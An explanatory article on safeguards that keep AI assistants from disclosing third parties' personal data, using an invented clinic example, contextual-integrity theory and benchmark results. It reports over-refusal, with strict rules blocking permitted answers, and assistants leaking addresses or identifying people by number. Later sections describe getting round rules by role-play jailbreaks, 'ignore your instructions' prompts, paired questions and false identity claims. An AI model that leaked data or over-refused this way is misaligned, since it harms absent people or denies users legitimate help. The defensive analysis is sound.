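# How conversational AI is kept from disclosing personal information about third parties: system-prompt rules and other safeguards

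## Where the information comes from and what counts as disclosing it

Users of conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes ask about people who take no part in the conversation. A user might ask for a former colleague's address, a summary of an email thread in which a cousin describes her divorce, or the name behind an unfamiliar phone number. The assistant may already have the answer or be able to look it up. To keep it from disclosing what it should not, the companies behind these products write rules into the text that precedes each conversation, train the model to withhold such information, try to remove facts from the model, restrict the records and web pages it can open, and run separate programs that check questions and replies.

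A third party is a person the conversation is about or touches on, other than the user or the operator (the company or developer that builds a product on a model). Research papers often use the same phrase for an outsider who receives a message from the assistant, so "third-party leakage" in a paper's title can mean something else. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses "non-user" for someone who never operates the assistant but whose information, voice or image ends up in it.

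Personal information is any fact that someone could tie to an identifiable person, whether or not it is online. Disclosure means giving such a fact to someone who should not get it. An assistant can disclose a fact by repeating it, confirming a guess, or giving a reply that lets the reader work it out.

### Where an assistant gets a fact about someone

Some facts are in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers have extracted memorised training text from GPT-2 and later from ChatGPT. For that reason, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat a trained model as a container of data. How far this exposes a private person's contact details is less clear. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) tested whether models could produce someone's phone number or email address from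 related details. The models almost never produced the phone number. The few successes were all in Russian, and in each of them the person's email address already contained the digits, so the number could be produced without memorisation. One of the models, MGPT3-13B, is small by current standards, and the result may not hold for people whose details appear on thousands of web pages. But the weights seem an unlikely source for the phone number of a private person, such as a nurse or a neighbour.

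The context window is a more likely source. It is all the text the model can read when it writes a reply. It holds the system prompt (instructions that the provider or operator places before the conversation), any uploaded files, notes saved from earlier sessions, and the conversation so far. The model processes all of this as a single sequence. As Darapaneni and colleagues explain, it handles instructions and documents as the same kind of input, so a rule against giving out a phone number may be only a few lines away from the number itself.

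Third parties get into that text through other people's material. Chen and colleagues list emails, messages, documents, calendars and images, all of which contain details about friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to share them. An uploaded contact list exposes everyone on it. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 short scenarios involving shared data of this sort. Six of the eight recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% when asked to identify the people other than the main subject. This gap matters because a model that doesn't identify a person in the data has no basis for withholding information about them. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which newer models have long since overtaken.

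Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini save notes about the user as plain text and bring them into later sessions. Users seldom write these notes themselves. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without a request, and 35% of the users had health information saved. The notes are mostly about the user, but they can also include information about family and colleagues. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts an email to a man's manager and mentions that he is talking to other companies about a job. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, Gemini sent emails for a user that included the names of family members and a mother's maiden name from its memory.

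Retrieval fetches documents, records or web pages into the context window. Unlike an uploaded file, retrieved information arrives only when a question calls for it, so the operator has a chance to stop it before the model reads it. That chance is easy to miss, because a search over a company's documents returns the same results to every user unless the operator restricts them by user.

Finally, a fact may not be written down anywhere but still follow from other facts. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest has mentioned that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. At a party, a man reveals that he was the first to confess to that priest. A guest who heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer, though nobody has said so. Nissenbaum asks whether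 norms that suit the lower-order facts are enough for the higher-order fact derived from them. With language models, the assistant can make the inference itself, or someone can make it after reading the assistant's reply, as Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *InferPriv* with messages that hinted at an illness without naming it.

### One request, from question to reply

In an invented example, a clinic has an assistant that patients and staff use for opening hours, appointments and rotas. The assistant can read staff records to answer questions about rotas. The record for Mara Lind, a nurse, gives her job, work extension and home telephone number, and shows that she is on sick leave for lymphoma. A patient asks the assistant for her home number.

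Before the patient types anything, the provider has trained the model to decline certain requests for private details. It may also have applied unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Unlearning doesn't protect Mara's number here, because the number is in the clinic's records, which the model wasn't trained on.

A filter can check the question when it arrives and block it. If the question gets through, the assistant's software searches the staff records, where access controls determine whether a patient's account can open Mara's record. (If the assistant searched the web instead, limits on searching for private people would apply at this step.) If the access controls work, the number never enters the context window, so later safeguards are not needed to protect it.

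If the record does come back, the software puts it into the context window with the patient's question and the system prompt. The system prompt contains a system-prompt rule, an instruction about which personal information to withhold, in this case home numbers and reasons for absence. When the model writes its reply, the rule and the model's training only make some replies more likely than others. An output filter, a program separate from the model, then checks the reply before the patient sees it. A filter that searches for strings of digits would catch the phone number but miss a sentence about Mara's treatment.

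After the patient reads the answer, it remains in the logs and may remain in the system's memory. Some systems also cache question-and-answer pairs to avoid computing the same reply twice. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that such a cache can serve one user an answer composed for another. If Mara's manager legitimately asks for her number on Monday, and the cache does not separate managers from patients, a patient who asks a similar question on Tuesday can receive the number without the model, the rule or the access control being used.

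### Why "it is public somewhere" does not settle the matter

Suppose Mara used to run a choir, and an old flyer with her home number is still online. Anyone could find the number, but that doesn't necessarily mean the clinic's assistant should repeat it.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued against this way of thinking. Her account, contextual integrity, defines privacy as information flowing in line with the norms of the setting it came from. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type (such as a diagnosis or a salary), and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information passes, such as with consent, in confidence, because the law requires it, or in exchange for money. Changing any one of the five can make it improper to share a fact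 that was proper to share before. Mara tells the clinic's personnel officer about her lymphoma, in confidence, so that she can take sick leave. When the assistant tells a patient, the subject and information type stay the same, but the sender, recipient and transmission principle have changed.

The same is true of the choir flyer. Mara gave her number to singers so that they could ring her about rehearsals. In the assistant's reply, her employer gives it to a patient just because the patient asked. Nissenbaum makes this point about putting court records online. She argues that one has to compare all five parameters before and after, in response to defenders who said that nothing had changed because the records were already public. Putting a file online makes it available to everyone, not just to people who go to the courthouse and ask for it.

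Nissenbaum states explicitly that her theory has no presumption against sharing information, and she rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. An assistant also gets the norms wrong if it refuses to give out Mara's work extension, which exists so that patients can ring it.

Two large survey experiments by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum support the theory. They found that people respond to all five parameters, and that a description which omits some of them means different things to different readers. *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critical article, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, and cites a study that found no dissenters among computer scientists who discuss it. The theory starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, then weighs interests, ethical and political values, and the purposes of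 the setting. Nissenbaum anticipates the objection that norms may be established because they suit the powerful. She also grants that some new practices have no obvious predecessor to compare them with. An assistant that will answer anyone's questions about anyone seems to be one of these.

In practice, an assistant rarely has all five values. The subject and the information type are usually in the question, but the assistant often has only the user's word for the recipient and the condition.

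### Six questions about Mara Lind

A user can seek the home number or the illness in several ways. The user can ask for the fact (a direct question), ask whether a guess is right (a confirmation question), or ask for something that implies the fact (an indirect question). The user can also paraphrase any of these questions or add a false claim of authority. In a reverse lookup, the user starts with the fact and asks who the person is.

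| Type of question | What the user asks the clinic's assistant | What would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is Mara Lind's home number? | The number |
| Paraphrase | How could I get hold of Mara in the evening? | The number |
| False claim of authority | The direct question, from someone who pretends to be her manager | The number |
| Confirmation | Is her number ...? | "Yes", or a correction |
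| Reverse lookup | Whose number is this? | Her name |
| Indirect | Who is off for chemotherapy? | Her name |

The last three are difficult for any safeguard that looks for sensitive content in the reply. The safeguard needs to protect the link between a name and a fact, and the user has already supplied one of the two. "Yes" is not personal information by itself, and neither, usually, is the name of a nurse at the clinic where she works. Mara's record does not contain the word "chemotherapy", so the model has to infer it from "lymphoma". If it then replies "Mara Lind", it has told a stranger that she has cancer.

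A false claim of authority is a different problem, because it misrepresents who will receive the information. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) sort requests by whether the situation calls for the information and whether the person asking is entitled to it. For example, another shopper on an online marketplace might ask for a buyer's home address during a chat about laptops, and so might a shopper who happens to work for a courier firm. After a purchase, someone in the retailer's marketing team or delivery team might ask for it. Only the delivery team should get it. The researchers then had language models play both sides of such conversations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the holder of the information always refused when there was neither need nor entitlement and always shared when there were both. It disclosed information more often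 to a person with no entitlement when a genuine process required the information than to a person who held a relevant job elsewhere when nothing called for it. These were simulated people guarding their own details, on a model that is no longer new, so the result is only suggestive for a clinic's assistant. It suggests that someone who wants Mara's number would do better with a story about her sick pay, which really does have to reach her, than with a job title alone.

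A small test shows how unevenly commercial products handle these questions. In May 2026, after MIT Technology Review had reported on chatbots that gave out people's phone numbers, the Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his own. ChatGPT gave him a former number he had used for many years and an old address, apparently from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he had made in 2016. When asked for another number in California, it gave one belonging to a different man of the same name, who had no connection with the request and arguably had the most reason to complain.

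Grok and Claude refused to give the phone number, even when Novak told Grok it was a matter of life and death and told Claude that the journalist had once given him the number and he had forgotten it. Perplexity also withheld the number but gave his username on Signal, a messaging app, which is another way to reach him. Gemini declined to give a number and pointed to his published email addresses. When he typed in one of his phone numbers and asked whose it was, Gemini named him, but the other four chatbots would not.

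This is limited evidence, because one journalist was asking about himself and used a number he gives out freely, which Gemini may reasonably have treated as published. The test doesn't show what Gemini would do with a number its owner keeps private. It does show that a chatbot that refuses to give out a person's number may still identify the person if given the number. The old address illustrates the point about public documents better than the invented flyer does, because it had been public all along in a file that hardly anyone would have opened.

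### Leakage rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of how well a safeguard works is the leakage rate, the share of test conversations in which the assistant discloses protected information. This rate is a poor guide by itself because, as Huang and colleagues observe, an assistant that never answers would leak nothing but also complete no task. The second measure is therefore over-refusal, which some papers call over-secrecy. It occurs when the assistant withholds information that the person asking is entitled to.

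*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports both leakage and how often the same system answered permitted questions. The experiment gave a model, qwen3.6, the profiles of two people in a shared virtual environment and let one ask about the other. When the question concerned something the other person had never said aloud, the model disclosed it 47.5% of the time. A line in the system prompt telling it to use only what people had said aloud reduced this to 24.4%, and a stricter line declaring each profile confidential to its owner reduced it to 8.8%. The experiment also included 40 questions about things the other person *had* said aloud. The model answered 75.0% of these with no added line and 61.5% with the milder one, a difference that could be chance in so small a sample. With the strict line it answered 20.5%. An operator who measured only leakage would have chosen the strict line without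 seeing this drop.

A leakage rate also depends on how many tries one allows. Suppose the clinic finds that 5% of questions about Mara's number succeed. If $p$ is the chance that one question leaks and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A leak is more likely than not after fourteen attempts. To keep the risk over twenty attempts to 5%, the clinic would need a leakage rate of about 0.26% per question, or roughly one in 390.

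Real attempts are rarely independent. The 5% might consist of a few wordings that always work and many that never do, in which case rewording a failed question may help a lot, but repeating it won't. *FORGETMENOT* reports a case where leaks added up over many attempts. In its email test, Gemini had a leakage rate of 31.9%, yet 71% of the personal details leaked at least once. The leakage was uneven, with only 10% of identifiers getting out. Huang and colleagues account for repeated attempts in their scoring by sampling five replies to each request and counting the case as a leak if any of them reveals the attribute, because a disclosure can't be undone.

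Independence matters just as much when an operator stacks one safeguard on another. Suppose the first misses 5% of leaks and the second misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of the leaks that get past the first, so 0.5% get past both (0.05 × 0.10). If the second misses every leak that the first misses, it adds nothing, and 5% get through, ten times as many. If it misses half of them, 2.5% get through.

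We have good reason to expect something worse than 0.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give a third. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. The study measured wrong quiz answers rather than missed leaks, so the 60% doesn't belong in the calculation above, but it is evidence against assuming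 that a second model checking the first will fail in different places.

Darapaneni and colleagues work through the same multiplication for a pipeline much like the clinic's, using detection rates they chose for illustration. In their most useful case, multiplying doesn't lower the success rate, because a request for a document the user has no right to see looks like any other request and passes the model, the filter on questions and the filter on replies every time. Access control on the document cuts the success rate to 2%. The two filters block 4.9% of legitimate requests. On those numbers, adding a third filter to protect Mara's record would block more legitimate requests without reducing the leak.

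## Rules in the system prompt: how they work and what they achieve in ordinary use

A system-prompt rule, such as the clinic's ban on giving out home numbers, works only by influencing how the model computes a reply, because no separate program enforces it.

A language model writes a reply in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

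$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The rule changes the tokens' scores, but the exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. Suppose, to simplify, that a reply about Mara's number can begin in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to the number. If the scores are equal, each has a probability of 50%. If the rule puts the refusal 4 points ahead, the chance of the number falls to $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 1.8%. A lead of 6 points lowers it to about 0.25%.

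Many products discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, so if the gap is wide enough, a particular wording of the question may never get the number. Other wordings produce different scores, though, and the clinic can only test a sample of the questions patients might type. The record also affects the scores, because models easily copy text from the context window and a question about a phone number makes the numbers in Mara's record likely continuations.

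### Whose instructions count for more

The context window contains text from several parties, whose instructions may conflict. Providers therefore train their models to give priority to the provider's own rules, then the operator's, then the user's. Instructions in a retrieved document or web page have no authority of their own, and the model should treat them as information about the document. Markers in the input show where each party's text begins, and in training the provider rewards replies that follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

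So a patient should not be able to cancel the clinic's rule by telling the assistant to ignore it. Some users try to claim more authority by making part of their message look like a notice from the provider. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the published instructions for one of its Claude models, tells the model that users can add text that claims to come from Anthropic, and that genuine reminders never loosen the model's restrictions.

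The model has learned this ranking in training, so the ranking too only makes some replies more likely than others. It also applies only when instructions conflict. A patient who asks how to reach Mara in the evening isn't contradicting anyone's instructions, and whether the clinic's rule covers the question depends on its wording. Mara has no rank because she gives the assistant no instructions. Her interests count only as far as the provider or the clinic has written them down, or the provider has trained the model to respect them.

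### Four ways to write the clinic's rule

The shortest option is a general appeal to privacy:

> Respect people's privacy and do not share personal or confidential information about staff or patients.

This wording covers facts that nobody at the clinic thought to list, such as Mara's divorce, but it leaves unclear which facts count as personal information. Her work extension is personal information too, so one model may withhold it, while another may give out her home number because it appears in a staff directory. The wording also treats a patient and Mara's manager alike, so the manager may have to argue for a number she needs.

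The clinic could list forbidden fields instead:

> Never give out a staff member's home telephone number, home address, diagnosis or reason for absence.

The list is easy for a model to apply to direct questions and easy for the clinic to test. But it omits Mara's personal mobile number. It doesn't clearly cover a patient who types in a number and asks whether it is Mara's, because the patient is asking the assistant to confirm the number rather than provide it. It permits an answer to "Who is off for chemotherapy?" because the answer is only a name, even though that name reveals a person's treatment. The list also prevents Mara's manager from getting her home number.

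A rule about who may receive what deals with the manager:

> Patients may have a staff member's name, job and work extension. A manager may also have the home number of someone in her own team, to arrange cover. Only the personnel officer may have the reason for an absence. Share nothing else about staff. Go by the account type shown above, whatever the user claims.

This is the closest of the four to contextual integrity, because it specifies the recipient, the type of information and, for the manager, the condition. It lets patients have the work extension and gives someone pretending to be a manager nothing extra. But it depends on the clinic's software putting a verified account type in the context window, since otherwise the model has only the user's word. The clinic also can't foresee every legitimate request, and an ambulance crew asking about Mara's medication would get nothing. The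 wording does little to help a model notice that a name can reveal a diagnosis.

For that, the clinic could ask for a check of each information flow, step by step:

> Before replying, list every fact about a person that the reply would state, confirm or let the reader work out. For each one, note who it is about, who supplied it and on what condition, and who would receive it now. Drop any fact that this reader should not have under that condition. Then write the reply without showing the list.

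Before naming Mara in answer to the question about chemotherapy, a model that follows this instruction has to write down that doing so would reveal her cancer. The check makes each reply slower and more expensive. It also relies on the model's own judgment of who should receive which information, unless the clinic adds the rule about recipients. The list may be incomplete, since most of the models that Hussain and colleagues tested were poor at identifying people other than the main subject of shared data. The list also contains the facts the clinic wants to protect, so a product that lets users read the model's reasoning would disclose them.

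How much detail helps probably varies with the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company shortened its programming tool's instructions because its newest models worked better with fewer of them, and it now tries to steer the models more through context than through prohibitions. This experience comes from programming and doesn't justify dropping the rule about recipients, but it's worth testing whether a line explaining why nurses keep their home numbers private works better than another prohibition.

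### What a large provider publishes

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, so anyone can see what a large provider writes for the general public. On other people's personal information it writes very little. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has no general rule about it. Neither does Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a less capable line of models, in its version of 9 November. (Fable 5.1's successor came out that same day, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

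A few lines relate indirectly to disclosing personal information. The Fable 5.1 prompt bars the model from using a name the user hasn't given, including one it has inferred from an email address or username, which would rule out some reverse lookups. But Anthropic put this line in a passage about what the model can verify, and the stated reason is that the model can't check who someone is. The same prompt discourages claims about any individual's mental state, conditions or motivation. The Opus 5 prompt has neither line, only a reminder that Claude can't diagnose anyone with a mental health condition. The Opus 5 prompt also limits refusals to requests where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", so the model has to judge whether giving out a nurse's home number meets that standard.

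The Fable 5.1 prompt is much more exact about song lyrics, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out the day after its release. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes a new passage that bars the model from reproducing lyrics even in part, or when the user pastes in lines one at a time and calls the song their own. After one refusal, the model must keep refusing narrower or reworded versions of the request. It must also rely on its own knowledge of a work's age over the user's word. Similar clauses for home numbers would address partial disclosure, paraphrased requests and false claims of authority, most of which the clinic's list of forbidden fields does not cover. Willison doubts it is a coincidence that the passage appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

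The published text is also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions, the model described detailed rules for using it. It attributed them to separate blocks of instructions that the product adds when a feature is switched on, including blocks for memory, past chats and web search. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one explains how it knew about the tool. Those features also bring in most of the information about other people, so a rule about third parties could well be in the unpublished blocks. When Claude refused to give Matt Novak his own phone number in May 2026, an outsider couldn't tell whether the refusal came from such a block, from training or from a filter.

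The clinic would get none of this text anyway. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, the interface through which developers build their own products. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Claude's consumer prompt than through the API with no system prompt. Those tests covered harm in general, and the results may not hold for privacy, but an operator shouldn't assume that its own product will behave like the Claude app.

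### Early tests and PrivacyBench

In *Can Language Models Be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?* (2023), Yang Chen, Ethan Mendes and colleagues introduced PrivQA, a benchmark that measures how well models follow instructions to withhold a category of personal information, or information about a group of people, while still answering other questions. They also tested self-moderation, in which the model checks its answer against the instruction before giving it. This improved protection considerably, although simple adversarial prompts could get round it. The models they tested are long out of date, and PrivQA's lasting contribution is its method of scoring protection and usefulness together.

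Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVACYBENCH*, tested assistants in longer conversations. They generated four fictional communities with 48 members and almost 32,000 documents, including messages, blog posts, purchase histories and chats with an AI assistant. In these documents they planted secrets, each with a list of the people allowed to know it. An assistant then answered on behalf of one member, using documents retrieved from that member's files. A second model played another person and tried to learn the secret, either by asking for it or by steering the conversation towards it. Each conversation ended after ten rounds or at the first leak. As at the clinic, the person whose secret was at stake took no part in the conversation.

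One version of the assistant had a prompt that only asked it to imitate the member. The other also had an explicit instruction to safeguard the member's secrets, which is closest to the clinic's general appeal. Across five models, the instruction cut the average leakage rate from 15.80% to 5.12%. Over-refusal fell as well, from 35.74% to 27.80%. (A plain average of the figures for each model gives slightly different results, with leakage falling from 16.2% to 6.1%.)

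Surprisingly, a privacy instruction made the assistants more likely to share secrets with people who were allowed to know them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the instruction helped the models understand the access rules. The baseline may also have been unusually evasive, because an assistant that only has to sound like a particular person has little reason to work out who is allowed to know what, and it can stay in character by dodging questions.

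The instruction's effect varied widely between models. On direct questions, Llama-4-Maverick's leakage fell from 18.72% to 0.46%, while Kimi-K2's rose from 14.58% to 18.13%. On indirect questions, Kimi-K2's leakage fell from 14.19% to 11.71%. GPT-5-Nano leaked less with the instruction, but its over-refusal on indirect questions rose from 23.92% to 38.36%. An operator that chose its wording based on the averages across models and used it with Kimi-K2 could have increased leakage on direct questions.

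Even 5.12% probably understates the leaks that would matter to the clinic, because the researchers counted a leak only when the assistant revealed the core of a secret explicitly and completely. A remark that Mara is "having a hard time with the treatment" might not have counted.

The instruction made almost no difference to how often the secret reached the model. In conversations with people who shouldn't have known the secret, the software retrieved a document containing it on 62.80% of turns without the instruction and 62.34% with it. This is expected, because the search runs before the model reads anything. Once the secret had been retrieved, only the model could withhold it from the person asking.

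Given 322 short chat excerpts, half of them containing a secret, four of the five models identified every secret and Qwen3-30B missed one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models fail at enforcement, meaning that they recognise sensitive information but don't consistently act on that recognition. This seems right but incomplete, because spotting a secret in a short excerpt is easier than working out, several rounds into a conversation, whether a particular person may hear it.

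### MuPPET and the step-by-step check

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of wording, comparing general instructions with a step-by-step check. The researchers generated 562 workplace group chats in which an assistant speaks for one employee. The assistant has notes from the employee's earlier conversations, which mix private matters with practical constraints. Each chat ends with an ordinary question, such as who can take the weekend shift. A good answer might convey that the employee would rather not work extra hours, but leave out the chronic illness behind that preference. The researchers counted a reply as a leak if it stated or strongly implied the private fact, and as useful if it answered the question and drew on at least one harmless detail from the notes.

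The protected person here is the assistant's own user, so she isn't strictly a third party. But the task is much like the clinic assistant's when a colleague asks whether Mara can cover Saturday.

The researchers took the general instructions, which came in three strengths, from CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants with memory. The step-by-step method, PrivacyChecker, breaks the privacy reasoning into explicit stages and can be written entirely into the system prompt. The table gives results for four of the seven models, with the strongest of the general instructions.

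| Model | Leakage, no rule | Leakage, strongest general instruction | Leakage, PrivacyChecker | Useful replies, no rule | Useful replies, strongest general instruction | Useful replies, PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.88% | 54.11% | 27.60% | 69.93% | 66.55% | 53.38% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.53% | 51.35% | 31.07% | 81.14% | 77.40% | 74.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.14% | 9.17% | 17.92% | 74.91% | 65.83% | 73.67% |
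| GPT-5.5 | 49.02% | 9.30% | 12.90% | 82.03% | 65.84% | 71.89% |

In the five small open models in the study, the strongest general instruction lowered leakage by 4 to 13 percentage points, while PrivacyChecker's step-by-step check lowered it by 19 to 37. PrivacyChecker also reduced useful replies by 7 to 17 points. The milder instructions had almost no effect on these models.

Ruzzetti and colleagues describe PrivacyChecker as the more effective approach overall, but in their results for the two large commercial models, the strongest general instruction prevented more leaks, though it made the replies less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PrivacyChecker cut leakage by more than half and reduced usefulness by only about one point, which looks like the better trade-off for most operators. A clinic whose main fear is a leaked diagnosis might still prefer the general instruction. Neither model is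 its maker's latest, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison on whatever model it uses.

Stronger wording didn't always help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked slightly more with the medium instruction (29.08%) than with the mild one (27.01%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that each stricter phrase adds protection.

Another experiment in the study comes close to testing a rule about recipients. The researchers added a note naming the participants who should not receive the private information, and GPT-5.5 then leaked it in 26.71% of group chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 23.46%. These rates are well below those with no rule, though the comparison is rough because they come from separate experiments. When the researchers told the models that only one person would read the reply and that they should avoid the subject with that person, leakage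 fell to 14.22% and 9.88%. The clinic's rule about recipients would therefore probably work better in a private chat with one patient than in a channel that the whole staff can read.

To find out why the models leaked, Ruzzetti and colleagues gave them simpler tasks based on 200 of the chats, such as identifying the participants or judging whether a fact was suitable for the whole group. The small Llama models often failed to identify who was in the conversation. When the large commercial models leaked, they had usually either misjudged what was suitable for the group or passed all the simpler tasks. The second pattern matches the PrivacyBench finding that models reveal secrets they have correctly identified as secrets. A step-by-step check seems best suited to this second pattern, because it makes the model apply its correct judgements before it answers. If the model has misidentified who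 is reading, the error will probably carry through every step.

### Why operators use rules in spite of the leaks

A system-prompt rule is the easiest safeguard for an operator to add. It requires no retraining or new software, and in PrivacyBench a single instruction removed about two-thirds of the leaks. The step-by-step check uses more computation because the model writes much longer reasoning for every reply, but it too requires only a change to the prompt.

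A change to the system prompt also takes effect at once. Anthropic published one version of the Opus 5 prompt on 30 October 2026 and another on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes an update for that much older model, also dated 9 November. When tests showed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and had room for improvement in child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with the problems by updating the consumer system prompt. An operator that discovers its assistant confirms home numbers can add "or confirm" to its rule the same day. It would then need to measure leakage and over-refusal again, since Kimi-K2's results show that a sensible instruction can backfire. It would also need to repeat these measurements whenever it changes the model.

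A prompt can also supply facts that the model could not have learned. Anthropic uses the Opus 5 prompt to tell the model about export controls that the US government imposed and lifted after the model's training data ended. The clinic can likewise describe its own circumstances, such as who manages whom or which account types exist, and norms that apply only there. Suppose a nurse gets a court order against a former partner. The clinic used to tell any patient who wanted an appointment with her which days she works, but giving out that information could now endanger her. A filter that looks for phone numbers and diagnoses would let a rota through. The clinic can add one sentence telling the assistant to stop giving out any nurse's working days. Because the rule covers all the nurses, the clinic doesn't have to put her name or the reason into the context window.

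## How system-prompt rules fare under rewording and pressure

A former partner who wants to know a nurse's working days is unlikely to give up after one refusal. He can reword the question, pretend to be a colleague, or work toward the answer across twenty harmless-looking messages. The group chats in MuPPET ended with ordinary questions from colleagues who weren't trying to learn the secret, so its leakage rates are a poor guide to what he could learn from the clinic's assistant.

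### Rewording, translation and role-play

Chen, Mendes and colleagues made some early measurements with their PrivQA benchmark. In one category of questions, GPT-3.5 failed to withhold the answer 6.6% of the time, even though it checked its own answers first. When the researchers preceded the same questions with a well-known role-play prompt that cast the model as a character with no restrictions, the failure rate rose to 64.6%. GPT-4's rose from 0% to 22.6%. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore its instructions raised its failure rate less, to 17.7%.

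Role-play probably gets past a rule by changing which reply fits the text so far. A character with no restrictions wouldn't refuse, so a model playing one becomes more likely to answer.

Providers have since had three years to train newer models against such prompts, but the evidence from those years is limited. *I tried jailbreaking a 10 system prompts like this* (Anand, 2025), an informal test of whether users could override system prompts, found that only 22% of models refused to give personal information. The sample included large commercial models and open models, and the open models did much worse.

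Another PrivQA result is probably less outdated, because it depends more on what the rule covers than on how well the model obeys it. Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that each fell outside the rule, but the answers together pointed to the protected fact. GPT-3.5 withheld locations almost perfectly when asked directly but failed every time with the paired questions. At the clinic, the former partner could ask which nurse runs the diabetes sessions and then ask which days the sessions are held. Neither question mentions anyone's working days, and patients have good reasons to ask both.

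PrivQA also showed that a rule about a group protects only the people the model recognises as members. GPT-4 nearly always withheld information about the most famous people in a protected group, but did so only about 60% of the time for the most obscure. GPT-3.5's rate fell from about 80% for the most famous to 20% for the most obscure. A rule that protects "private individuals" could fail in the same way, since the model may have too little information about someone to tell that the rule applies to them.

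A system-prompt rule may also work less well when the question is in another language. A rule in English affects a question in Latvian only as far as the model has learned to connect the two, and the model has usually seen far less Latvian than English. It is not yet clear how much this matters for privacy rules. Two of the most relevant recent experiments, *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) and the two-model conversations of Ebead and colleagues, used only English. A clinic whose patients write in several languages would have to run its own tests in each.

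### False claims about who is asking

An assistant can't verify who a user is from the user's claim alone. In *We Doxxed Our Own Teammate Using ChatGPT*, Kanary reports that assistants refused a blunt request for a home address but complied when the user claimed to be the person whose address it was. Kanary is a company that helps people get their details taken down, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

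Ebead and colleagues measured this more carefully by simulating 756 conversations, across seven set-ups, between someone who holds private details and someone who asks for them. The table shows how many of the 27 conversations of each kind ended in disclosure.

| Model holding the information | No need, no relevant role | No need, relevant role elsewhere | Real need, wrong person | Real need, right person |
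|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 16 | 27 |
| The same, with a sceptical character | 0 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with a trusting character | 14 | 24 | 17 | 27 |
| The same, choosing by consequences | 4 | 15 | 17 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 6 | 18 | 27 |

A real need for the information was enough to make each model give it to the wrong person in 12 to 18 of 27 conversations. In one scenario, a billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund, and the student gives them to a classmate who asks. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong person a home address in eight of nine conversations, but a social security number or similar identifier in only two of nine.

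The sceptical character comes closest to a privacy rule, because the researchers created it by adding text about someone who checks before sharing. With that text, the model disclosed information to the wrong person in 12 conversations, down from 16, but it also turned away the rightful recipient five times. Each count covers only nine scenarios, repeated three times, so the drop could be due to chance. The models were also playing people who guard their own details, and an assistant with an explicit rule about protecting someone else's details might do better.

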